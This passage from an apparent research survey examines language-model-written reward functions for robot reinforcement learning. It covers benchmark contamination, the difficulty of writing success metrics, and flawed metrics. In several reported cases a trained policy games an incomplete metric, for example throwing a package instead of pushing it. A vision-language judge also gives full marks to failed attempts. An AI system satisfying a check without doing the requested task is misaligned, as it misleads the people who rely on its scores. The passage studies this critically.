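It was also hard to tell what caused the gains from revision. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the one-attempt prompt the same description of the environment and advice about common faults. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six comparisons between one attempt and revision remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Wang and colleagues limit their claims to sparse tasks with reliable structured variables, trained with PPO, and say the results do not extend to rewards computed from raw images or to arbitrary robotics tasks.

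### Could the models have seen the answers?

The expert reward for a public benchmark is usually public code, and a language model may have trained on it. If the model recalls that code, its success is weak evidence that it can write rewards for tasks where nobody has written one.

Ma and colleagues thought GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned much about their two benchmark suites, because its knowledge cutoff was September 2021 and both suites came out around then or later. This was a fair argument for Bi-DexHands, which dates from 2022. It was weaker for Isaac Gym, because the Isaac Gym paper appeared in August 2021 and, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, researchers had already used many of its tasks widely in other simulators. The argument did not cover their extra test on the MuJoCo Humanoid, which comes from a 2016 library, and it would not cover Text2Reward's ten Meta-World tasks, which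 date from 2020. GPT-4's prompts for the Meta-World tasks contained no example code, but the model might have memorized some during training.

The defence fails for current models. MLREF runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, R²E on Qwen3-Max, and LARGE on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all released years after the four robot suites. Ma and colleagues also promised to publish the rewards Eureka generated, so a newer model may have trained on both the experts' code and code that an earlier search selected using F.

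A model does not necessarily recall benchmark code just because the code was available. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o, the success rate on Bottle Cap, a Bi-DexHands task, fell from 0.987 to 0.041. GPT-4o came out in 2024, two years after the benchmark, so public code was evidently not enough for it to succeed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newer model, may reason better, remember better or both, and this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

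The most direct test in these papers of whether GPT-4 reproduced the experts' rewards is the correlation between those rewards and Eureka's. The correlation was weak for most rewards on the Isaac Gym tasks, and lower on harder tasks. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 was not reproducing the experts' rewards wholesale.

But two rewards can be closely related and still have a low correlation. The pulling term in the cabinet reward is exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer has opened. It ranks every drawer position in the same order as a plain reward of x, yet their correlation is only about 0.76 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 0.39. Revision during the search could also make a reward less similar to the remembered one it started from.

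A stronger test would ask a model to reproduce the expert's code without showing it the environment. Another would change the variable names and target values, then check whether the model's rewards get worse. Comparing the structure of two rewards also helps a little. The expert reward in LARGE's simulator scores each hop between satellites mostly on its own, while the one that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ranks the chosen satellite against the other available neighbours. That doesn't look like recall of the expert's code, but it is only one case.

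### How much could the missing tasks matter?

Suppose that people want rewards for some large set of tasks. A share p of these tasks have a success metric, and a system's mean success rate on them is m1. On the rest, its mean success rate would be m0. Then

overall success = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0.

A benchmark that contains only tasks with metrics, and represents those tasks fairly, reports m1. It therefore overstates overall success by

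m1 − overall success = (1 − p)(m1 − m0).

In an invented example, a benchmark contains 30% of all tasks (p = 0.3), and average success is 0.8 on those tasks (m1) and 0.4 on the rest (m0). Average success across all tasks is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, but the benchmark score is 0.80. The gap is 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.28.

In practice m0 is unknown. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, overall success in the same example lies between 0.24 and 0.94. The width of that range is 1 − p, or 0.7, so more training runs on the benchmark would make the estimate of m1 more precise without narrowing the range.

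We can't estimate p from the table. About 95% of its entries had a human reference, but that reflects how researchers choose test tasks, not what users want. To estimate p, we would first have to list tasks that users want, whether or not anyone could score them.

Even the sign of the bias is unmeasured. There are good reasons to expect m0 to be lower than m1. Tasks without a metric have no expert reward for tuning the training settings and no published solution for the model to remember, and many are hard to specify. But some may be easy to do and just tedious to define. Xie and colleagues counted success rates of 94% to 100% on six locomotion tasks without metrics, while six of their seven ManiSkill2 tasks, which all had metrics, were not fully solved. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that the benchmark understates overall success. They are weak evidence, though, because Xie and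 colleagues chose the six locomotion tasks and judged the results themselves.

### The case for shared tasks

A researcher who invents a new task for each method can't tell whether a better score comes from the method or from an easier task. Shared task suites remove that doubt and let other groups repeat the work. Liu et al. and Chang et al. both reran Eureka and RF-Agent on the cabinet task, with different language models. Eureka's rewards averaged 0.397 in one paper and 0.382 in the other, and RF-Agent's averaged 0.701 and 0.816. These results agree well, given standard deviations of around 0.2, and RF-Agent scored higher in both papers.

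The agreement does not extend to every task. On Shadow Hand, Eureka's rewards scored 17.11 in MLREF's tests and 4.93 in R²E's. Eureka was slightly ahead of RF-Agent in MLREF's tests but well behind it in R²E's. The two papers used different language models and may have trained for different lengths of time. A shared task therefore makes methods comparable within a paper, where everything else is the same, but not necessarily between papers.

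When benchmarks share a small set of tasks, one unusual task can also influence many results. R²E's main result for Isaac Gym is an average normalised score of 2.49 over six tasks, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent. R²E scores 8.13 on the cabinet task, which involves opening a drawer, because the expert reward reached a success rate of only 0.123. Without this task, R²E's average falls to 1.36 and its lead over RF-Agent shrinks from 0.34 to 0.11.

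These problems are reasons to report results task by task and to add new tasks. The suites are still worth keeping, since the problems are visible only because several groups published scores on the same tasks. LARGE has the opposite weakness, because it takes reward design into a new field but offers comparisons only with one expert reward and with shortest-path routing.

### Rewards for training language models

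In RLAR, the agent being trained is itself a language model, and a rollout is its answer to a question. A second system, which runs on GPT-5, selects how to score each answer. It can use an existing scoring tool, download a suitable reward model from the internet, or write a checking program in Python. Feng and colleagues used RLAR to train two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Most of the tasks Feng and colleagues use come from areas where someone had already defined success. Mathematics questions have a correct number, and programming problems have unit tests. For translation, half of the test score is BLEU, a formula that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and the other half is a rating from GPT-5. Only open-ended chat has no formula, and GPT-5 alone judges it. Chat makes up about 23% of the training questions they list and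 5% of the test questions.

In language model training, unlike in robotics, the success metric can often serve as the reward. A robot arm moving at random almost never opens a drawer, but a language model already answers some mathematics questions correctly, so a reward given only for correct answers can still guide training. A checking program that RLAR writes for mathematics does nearly the same job as the success metric, so it is less surprising that the trained model scores well on that metric.

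RLAR's results for Llama fit this pattern, though not perfectly. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 60.5 to 73.6. On one translation test, the BLEU score rose by 5.7 points while GPT-5's rating of the translations fell by 2.4. The chat rating fell from 69.0 to 67.0. Training with rewards that people had chosen for each subject lowered the GSM8K score to 42.4, even though the mathematics reward used the same measure as the test, exact numerical agreement. Matching the reward to the metric therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, particularly when one model trains on several subjects at once. Training on GPT-5's ratings raised the chat score to 71.3, but GPT-5 also graded the test.

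## Is a success metric easier to write than a reward function?

Eureka cannot start until somebody has written the success metric, F. How much that matters on a new task depends on how hard F is to write. If F is one obvious line, the user can write it in a minute and leave the reward function to the language model. But if F is about as hard to write as the reward function, the user still has a difficult function to write.

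### The case for a harmless dependence

A success metric only has to detect when the task is finished, while a reward function has to guide an untrained agent to that point, through situations its author may not have foreseen. The sizes of the reward function's terms also have to suit each other, the discount factor and the training algorithm. For example, someone may know what an open drawer looks like without knowing how much reward a robot should get for touching the handle.

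Most of the metrics that Ma and colleagues list for Eureka's 29 benchmark tasks are very short. Nineteen compare one quantity with one threshold, as the cabinet task's metric does. Two count how many times in a row a threshold is met, and two combine several conditions. The other six are measurements, such as how long a pole stays up or how fast a robot runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) calls sparse rewards "conceptually simple to understand and implement".

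A simple metric can still be a poor reward for training. On the cabinet task, policies trained on the bare metric (Eureka's "Sparse" baseline) did worse than those trained on GPT-4's reward, even though both were evaluated on that metric. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a simulated human arm that has to press the correct coloured button. With a bonus for success but no reward for getting closer, the success rate stayed below 25%, and the arm mostly managed only the green button. The success rate also stayed below 25% with a reward for getting closer but no bonus.Having both gave near-perfect success under most of the penalties for physical effort that the researchers tried. The bonus defined the task correctly, but training also needed a distance term like the one GPT-4 put into its cabinet code.

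A metric also stays valid when the training method changes, but a reward may not. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this on a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid. They scored each agent by how many steps it spent not hungry over 5,000 training episodes. One reward function averaged 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with another standard algorithm, A2C. Across 107 reward functions, the ranking under DDQN had almost no correlation with the ranking under A2C. Booth and colleagues advise practitioners to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. On the optimistic view, F is the first definition, and the language model can write the second.

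### The chicken-and-egg objection

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) replaces F with human comparisons of behaviour. It describes Eureka's requirement for a fitness measure as a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", arguing that someone who could design a good one could arguably design an effective reward function just as easily. The paper refers to Polanyi's paradox, the idea that we know more than we can tell. For example, people can recognise good driving without being able to quantify what makes it good.

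The Gran Turismo team, Ma and colleagues, write that designing a metric is "not necessarily simpler than directly designing the reward function itself". Success may be too vague or complex to define numerically, as in one of their examples, "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship". In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) introduce LEARN-Opt, a system that writes its own metrics. They say that Eureka shifts the effort from designing the reward function to defining the metric, which can also be challenging, especially in new or ill-defined tasks.

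All three papers propose methods that work without F, so their authors have a reason to stress how much effort F takes, but none of them measured it.

Hazra and colleagues are partly right. If F can score each step, it is already a reward function, so anyone who can write F can also write a reward that states the task correctly. But their claim is about effective rewards, and a correct reward may still train badly, as the button task showed. The optimistic view also has a gap, because it assumes that people who can recognise success can write code that recognises it. For example, a passenger can tell a good driver from a bad one within minutes without knowing how to write F.

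### How experts do when they already have the metric

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water grid. The researchers supplied the success metric, which was the number of steps without hunger. The reward had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four one.

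Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing a near-optimal policy for it and comparing that policy's score with the score of the policy they computed from the bare metric. This removes most of the effect of luck in training. Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that failed the test in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards, 25 of 30, passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but more failed when the two were far apart.

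One participant's reward was 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This looks like a sensible ranking, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink forever. A rough calculation shows why, with food and water nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the small grid. The agent becomes thirsty on about one step in ten. If it stays at the water, it earns about

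0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

If it walks to the food without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps and then walks back thirsty, it earns

(9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1) / 28 = 0.13 per step.

And that is a lucky trip, since the chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or 39%.

The participant had rated each situation separately, but the agent maximises a sum over time. Booth and colleagues heard this reasoning from 83% of the experts, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The participants could have avoided the problem by using the metric as the reward, because every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% shaped their rewards. Shaping can speed up learning, and the score covered the whole of training, so they had some reason to do this.

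Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards, meaning that they had tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is less clearly a mistake, because they had chosen the final reward to suit their own algorithm and settings, which the test replaced.

The 53% figure casts some doubt on the claim that whoever can write F can write the reward just as easily. These experts were given F and had only four numbers to set in a tiny world, and more than half still got the reward wrong. But nobody asked them to write F, so the study can't show how often they would have got that wrong too. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a metric is often challenging as well.

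A later study supports the same conclusion. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD, to tune the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. All participants saw pairs of video clips, with an expert's preference for each pair and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert overall. Their final rewards led to an average landing success of 0.63, compared with 0.20 for the five who didn't see the score.

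The standard error for the group of five was also 0.20, about the largest possible with that average, so one person's reward succeeded on nearly every landing and the other four people's on almost none. Those five adjusted their weights 50 times on average, compared with 44 times for the six who had the score. The researchers themselves counted a landing as successful if at least one leg touched down on the landing pad.

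### Which tasks have easy metrics?

Twenty-three of Eureka's 29 benchmark tasks require the agent to bring something into a given state, such as an open drawer. The other six require it to maintain something, such as balance or speed. None of the 29 requires a particular manner of moving or a trade-off between aims as different as speed and safety. The benchmark therefore contains only the kinds of task for which metrics are easiest to write.

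For tasks that end in a definite state, a success metric is usually easier to write than a reward function. Whoever writes the metric has to name a variable and a threshold, and the hard part is getting the agent to reach that threshold. Hazra and colleagues list dexterous manipulation and driving among the tasks where a good fitness measure is especially hard to design. But 18 of Eureka's 20 two-handed dexterous manipulation tasks have a metric with a single threshold, because the outcomes are easy to check even though the movements are difficult.

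Short metrics can still contain mistakes. The Push Block metric printed by Ma and colleagues gives full marks when both blocks have reached their goals, half marks when only the left one has, and zero when only the right one has. Nothing in the task description explains the difference between left and right. The printed metric for opening a door outward requires a handle distance below 0.5, as do the metrics for the two door-closing tasks, while the metric for opening a door inward requires a distance above 0.5. This may be only a misprint, but if the inequality is also reversed in the real code, the search would favour rewards for the wrong behaviour.

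For tasks that require sustained performance, such as running fast or staying balanced, the metric usually gives a number at every step, so it can also serve as the reward. In Booth and colleagues' comparison of 107 rewards, the metric alone was the best reward for both PPO and A2C. Hazra and colleagues' claim is therefore nearly true for these tasks, but this does little harm because both the metric and the reward are easy to write. Shaping can still help, as the penalty for thirst did in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

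The objection is much stronger when the request is about how to move, such as walking with a natural gait. People easily recognise a natural gait, but whoever writes the metric would have to choose measurements to stand in for it, perhaps the evenness of the steps, the sway of the upper body and the energy used per metre, and then decide how much each one counts. The result would be a weighted sum much like a shaped reward, and just as open to error.

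Driving has many competing aims, and several of them are easy to measure separately. The difficulty lies in combining them. Muslimani and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, use an example in which a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4,

so it ranks above a parked car. Most people would rather leave that car parked. For the parked car to rank higher, a crash would have to cost more than 90. Someone who would tolerate fewer than one crash in a thousand trips would need a cost of at least 9,990. These numbers are hard to choose, and they are equally hard to choose whether they go into a reward function or a success metric.

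In racing, a success metric can become harder to write even when the car and the track stay the same. Ma and colleagues recount in the Gran Turismo paper that early racing agents drove alone, and minimising lap time was a straightforward goal. With other cars on the track, designers had to account for the subtleties of racing rules, and their reward functions became more complex. A success metric for clean racing would have to cover the same rules.

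### The missing comparison

Measuring how long success metrics and reward functions take to write, and how often they are wrong, would settle much of this dispute. One group of people would write metrics and another would write reward functions for the same new tasks, including some that specify how the task should be done and some with competing aims. Judges who had written neither would label a set of recorded rollouts, and the researchers would count how often each metric disagreed with those labels. The researchers would also train several policies on each reward function and ask the same judges to rate the results. If half of the reward functions were wrong, as in Booth and colleagues' study, and a fifth of the metrics were, about 40 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

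A limited literature search found no study that compared writing success metrics with writing reward functions, and none that tested people on writing success metrics alone. The closest work compares different ways of writing rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) timed people as they tuned four reward weights for a robot arm and measured how far the resulting behaviour fell short of the best possible. People worked faster and got better results when they designed a separate reward for each environment than when they designed one reward for all of them.

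Muslimani and colleagues give a practical reason for the shortage of user studies. Most tools for reward design, including those based on language models, require training runs that are too long for a participant to wait for. Waiting is less of a problem with success metrics, because a person could run a newly written metric on recorded rollouts and see its mistakes within seconds.

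## Does a high score on the metric show that the agent did what was asked?

A success metric can only check what its code computes, and the instruction may ask for more. In the appendix to the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues print every task's instruction next to its metric. For the Kettle task, the instruction tells the robot to hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and to pour the water into the bucket (small balls stand in for the water). The metric is

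F = 1 if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, otherwise 0.

A robot that brings the spout to the bucket without ever tilting the kettle gets the maximum score. Eureka's rewrite of the expert reward raised the score on this task from 0.11 to 0.91, but that increase is not evidence that the robot poured anything. The metric can also give a low score to a robot that did the task. If the distance is in metres, a robot that pours neatly from 10 centimetres above the bucket scores 0.

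Eight of the 20 task descriptions in Bi-DexHands, which includes Kettle, require the robot to use both hands. None of the 20 printed formulas refers to a hand, so a robot that opened the scissors with one hand would pass. The Bottle Cap description requires the hands to cooperate so that the cap doesn't fall, but its metric requires only a distance above 0.03, presumably between cap and bottle. A cap that drops to the floor would also meet that requirement.

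Some omissions are harmless because the physics forces the agent to follow the rest of the instruction anyway. In the Over task, the metric checks only where the object ends up, but the hands can't move from their bases, so throwing may be the only way to get it there.

### Descriptions that contradict the task

Four door tasks have a stranger problem. Their descriptions appear to ask for the opposite of what their names say:

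| Task name | What the description asks for | Handle distance that F requires |
|---|---|---|
| Door Close Inward | Open a closed door | Below 0.5 |
| Door Close Outward | Open a closed door | Below 0.5 |
| Door Open Inward | Close an open door | Above 0.5 |
| Door Open Outward | Close an open door | Below 0.5 |

If a small handle distance means a closed door, the metric matches the task's name for the first three tasks and its description for the fourth. Ma and colleagues took the official descriptions from the benchmark's repository where they could, so the confusion may have started there, or it may be a printing error in the appendix. Only the benchmark's code could show which door state each task rewards, so these apparent contradictions are not proven errors.

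Catch Over2Underarm has a similar problem. Its description requires two objects to be thrown at the same time, in the same words as the description of Two Catch Underarm. But its metric contains one distance, while the metric for Two Catch Underarm adds two distances.

Eureka could still do well on such tasks, because it selects rewards by F. Suppose the description says "close" but F counts opening as success. Most of GPT-4's first rewards might then teach closing, and all of those would score near zero. If one proposal in 50 rewarded opening, a batch of 16 would have a 28% chance of containing at least one, and the first batches of Eureka's five restarts would together have an 80% chance. If training on that reward worked, Eureka would keep it and build on it. The prompt's advice to start over after near-zero success rates also gives GPT-4 a reason to try the opposite. Each description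 also contains the task's name, so GPT-4 could have relied on the name instead.

A high final score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 understood the instruction. A direct test would run the same search with the correct instruction, a wrong instruction and no instruction, then compare the rewards before and after selection. Eureka's ablations vary the feedback, the search and the language model, but not the instruction.

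The paper's Push Block example gives some reason for doubt. The task has two blocks, each with its own goal. GPT-4's reward uses the position of only one object and gives credit for bringing it close to both goals. GPT-4 may have been too literal in following the description's instruction to push "the block". Ma and colleagues print this reward as an example of code that is cleaner than the expert's. They also print the benchmark's code for this task, which confirms that the unequal scoring of the left and right blocks is not a misprint.

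### A runner that people preferred

The instruction for the simulated Humanoid is to run as fast as possible, and the metric F measures speed, so the two agree. Ma and colleagues still acknowledge that a task metric "may not fully align with human intent", and they used the Humanoid to try an alternative.

In this version, GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's written comments replaced the automatic training report. The comments were deliberately colloquial. One said that the robot now walked like a duck, with its torso very low. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso and added a penalty for a low one. The next robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally but dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

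Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the robot trained on the Eureka reward that scored best on F. The students varied in their knowledge of reinforcement learning, and none had taken part in the research. A "large majority" preferred the robot trained on comments, although it ran a bit slower. If viewers had no preference, a group of 20 would split 15 to 5 or wider only about 4% of the time.

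The number of policies limits this study more than the number of students. All 20 students compared the same two policies on one task, so the study is good evidence about those two policies but little evidence about feedback in general. The students' preferences also don't show whether they cared about safety, stability or looks.

The study also does not show that the metric departed from the instruction. The instruction was to move fast, but viewers voted for the slower robot because they preferred something the instruction had left out. A metric that captured the instruction perfectly would still have given the faster robot the higher score.

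Their approval didn't guarantee that the reward code was right, either. The final code includes a term GPT-4 labelled as a penalty for jumping. Judging by the order of the variables in Eureka's observation code, this term uses the forces in two joints instead of the readings from the foot sensors. It also sums its count over all the simulated robots, so each robot loses the same amount regardless of which one jumped. The term probably did nothing useful, and no one could have learned that from F or the videos.

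### RDA and its alignment rate

In Eureka's formal problem, the metric F takes only a policy as input, so the score does not depend on the instruction. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replace F with a function S that takes both the policy and the instruction. They argue that rewards found by Eureka often produce policies that reach the goal in a way the instruction ruled out.

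The RDA system uses GPT-5 throughout. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a complex one, and writes reward functions with terms that correspond to the subtasks. RDA trains a policy with each candidate function and records three rollouts. GPT-5 then uses images from each rollout and the logged values of the reward terms to score every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written reason. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 revises the subtask that contributed most to the unwanted behaviour, if there is one, and then the reward code. The search runs for five iterations, with four candidates per iteration for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoid tasks.

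In one of the humanoid tasks, the robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. An early policy leaned on the box with its torso. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and noted that the reward for forward motion outweighed the reward for using the hands. It then changed the code to

forward reward = (reward for the box's forward speed) × min(left contact, right contact).

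If either hand is away from the box, the product is close to zero, so pushing with the torso no longer scores well. The contact values only approximate touch, because they are computed from each hand's distance to a point on the back of the box.

RDA depends on human success metrics too. Lee and colleagues show GPT-5 the benchmark's success condition and tell it to include a large bonus for meeting that condition. In the first reward for the package task, this bonus has a weight of 8, and all the other terms together have a weight of 1.1.

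Lee and colleagues test RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for a simulated humanoid. They compare it with the benchmarks' expert and sparse rewards and with their own version of Eureka. That version also runs on GPT-5, with the same instructions and computing budget but no image analysis. They take the success rate from the benchmarks' metrics and the alignment rate from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which rates how well videos match the instruction.

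| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Expert | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The package task most strongly supports Lee and colleagues' argument. Eureka's success rate there was 0.95 but its alignment rate was 0.29, because the robot threw the package to the goal. RDA's rates were 1.00 and 0.67. On Lift Peg Upright, a tabletop task, Eureka had a success rate of 1.00 and an alignment rate of 0.46. But these are the only two of the 16 tasks on which Eureka's success rate exceeded its alignment rate by more than 0.2, and its two rates were equal on the ManiSkill tasks as a whole. So the data show that an agent can score high without doing what was asked, but not that this is frequent.

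The package result also depends on how the instruction was worded. HumanoidBench has no task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them from the official task definitions. Throwing the package violates their instruction to maintain contact, which the success metric doesn't check. Eureka's reward was still a poor match for the instruction GPT-5 received, but part of the gap between success and alignment comes from Lee and colleagues' wording.

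### How much weight the alignment rate can bear

Lee and colleagues train three policies per task, each with a different random seed, and record five videos of each. GPT-4.1 rates every video four times on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 ratings. They are far from 60 independent observations. If σ_s, σ_v and σ_r are the standard deviations between seeds, between videos of one policy and between ratings of one video, the standard error of the average is

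√(σ_s²/3 + σ_v²/15 + σ_r²/60).

With invented values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, this comes to 0.176. Unlimited ratings per video would lower it only to 0.175, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having three policies.

The published values don't look like averages of 60 ratings either. According to the paper, the alignment rate is the average rating divided by 5. The lowest rating is 1, so the rate can't be below 0.2, yet some tasks have a rate of 0. All 64 values also match multiples of 1/24 after rounding. Six ratings per task on a scale from 0 to 4 would produce that pattern, but 60 ratings would be very unlikely to produce it. Lee and colleagues may have grouped or rounded the ratings in a way they don't describe.

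Results on two tasks suggest that GPT-4.1 made consistent mistakes, which more ratings would not correct. On one of them, basketball, RDA's alignment rate was 1.00 and its success rate was 0.00. The rating instructions reserve the top score for videos in which the robot achieves all the goals, but Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Without this task, RDA's lead over Eureka in HumanoidBench alignment shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

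On Plug Charger, RDA's alignment rate was again 1.00, but a third of its attempts failed. If failures were independent, the chance that all 15 videos showed successes would be about 0.2%, so GPT-4.1 almost certainly gave full marks to some failed insertions. The metric requires the charger to be within 5 millimetres of its final position, which is hard to judge from a video.

The comparison may also favour RDA. Its search selects rewards using scores from a vision-language model, and the final alignment rate comes from another vision-language model made by the same company. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 as the evaluator to limit this bias, but the two models could still make some of the same mistakes. Ratings from people who had seen neither the method's name nor the success rate would have been a useful check.

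An ablation on the package and charger tasks better supports the method itself. Adding the analysis of rollouts raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and average success from 0.55 to 0.83. Success is measured with the benchmarks' metrics, so the gain in success doesn't depend on GPT-4.1's judgement.

### Wrong metric, wrong reward or failed training

A score alone doesn't show whether the reward was bad, training failed, or the metric didn't match the request. On HumanoidBench's door task, for example, every method had a success rate of zero. The rewards may all have been bad, or 10 million training steps may have been too few.

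One rollout that people accept as correct would help to separate these faults. Someone could record it by steering the simulated robot by hand, and then run both the metric and the reward code on it:

- If the metric scores the accepted rollout as a failure, the metric is wrong. A neat pour from 10 centimetres would expose the Kettle metric in this way.
- If the trained policy does something unwanted but collects at least as much reward as the accepted rollout, the reward is wrong. RDA's basketball player may be an example, if holding on to the ball pays better than throwing it.
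- If the trained policy collects less reward than the accepted rollout, the training fell short of what the reward made possible.

More than one of these can be true. The test also doesn't detect when a metric is too lenient, like the one that counts a thrown package as a success. Detecting that fault requires a rollout that people judge a failure but the metric counts as a success.

### The case for keeping an imperfect metric

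A metric such as Kettle's at least gives the same result each time it runs on the same rollout, and anyone can read the formula and see that it leaves out the water. It is much harder to see why GPT-4.1 gave the basketball player full marks, since Lee and colleagues told it to return only a number.

A metric also costs almost nothing to run. Computing the alignment rates for 16 tasks, four kinds of reward and three seeds with the published procedure would take 3,840 queries to GPT-4.1, each with up to 50 images. Once OpenAI retires that model, other researchers will need a different judge, whose ratings may not be comparable with the old ones.

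People can repair a metric when they find a fault. The Kettle simulation represents water as balls, so a better metric could count how many end up in the bucket. A better metric for the package task could require contact throughout the push. Each repair makes the metric longer and means new results can't be compared with earlier ones, but people can inspect the new version too.

These are strong reasons to use fixed metrics for comparing search methods. But they don't make a metric a valid test of whether the agent followed the instruction, because a fixed metric that leaves out part of the instruction leaves it out in every run.

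## Can people judge the behaviour when no metric exists?

Text2Reward's six locomotion tasks had no expert reward. GPT-4 wrote rewards for them without seeing any example code, and Xie and colleagues jointly judged 100 rollouts per task by eye.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Move forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100% |
| Ant (four legs) | Move forward | 94% |
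| Ant | Lie down | 98% |
| Ant | Wave leg | 95% |

A back flip is easy to recognise, so the count for that task is unlikely to be far off. The other tasks leave more room for interpretation, such as how far the Ant has to move or how high it must lift its leg. "Lie down" proved ambiguous in the paper's own experiments. The first policy left the Ant's torso the wrong way up for the user, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward after a one-sentence comment. The success counts for these tasks might therefore depend on how strict the judge was.

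Xie and colleagues report no blinding and no comparison policy, so a rate of 95% could reflect a good reward, an easy task or lenient judging by people who had built the system. For "move forward", they could have trained comparison policies on the robots' default rewards, mixed clips of both sets of policies and measured how far each robot moved.

If all 100 rollouts came from one trained policy, 94 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 97% for that policy's success rate only.

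### Using people to steer the search

In REvolve, Hazra and colleagues let human comparisons of rollouts take the place of F in an evolutionary search:

1. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions. REvolve trains a policy on each and distributes them at random over 13 sub-populations. These evolve largely separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search.
2. People watch pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or call a tie. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work.
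3. A rating formula turns the choices into a fitness score for each policy.
4. REvolve picks a sub-population and then one or two parents from it, favouring high scores. GPT-4 either changes one term of a single parent or combines the best terms of two. Its prompt includes the viewers' comments.
5. After training and rating, a new reward function joins its sub-population only if it scores at least the average there. From time to time, functions move between sub-populations.

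The formula is the Elo system from chess. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings a and b, A's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

and after the comparison A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Beating an equal earns 16 points. Beating a policy rated 100 points lower earns about 12, and losing to it costs about 20.

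Hazra and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks: driving a car, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a five-fingered hand. They renamed the simulators' variables to make it harder for GPT-4 to recall published reward code. In each of seven generations, ten people judged 20 pairs each, for a total of 1,400 comparisons.

One baseline was Eureka with the same kind of human feedback. Two "Auto" versions, one of Eureka and one of REvolve, used a written metric and training statistics instead of people. There was also an expert reward for each task and, for driving, a human driver. A fresh group of evaluators then compared the best policies:

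| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

By the Elo formula, viewers should prefer REvolve's policy to the one trained on the expert reward about 74% of the time on all three tasks. They should prefer it to the policy from Eureka with human feedback 61% of the time for driving, 54% for the humanoid and 60% for the hand. By a rough calculation, chance alone will typically put a policy that is exactly as good as its opponents about 50 points away from 1500 after a few dozen comparisons. The lead over the expert rewards is probably real, but the 29-point lead over Eureka on the humanoid may be due to chance.

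### The written metric comes back

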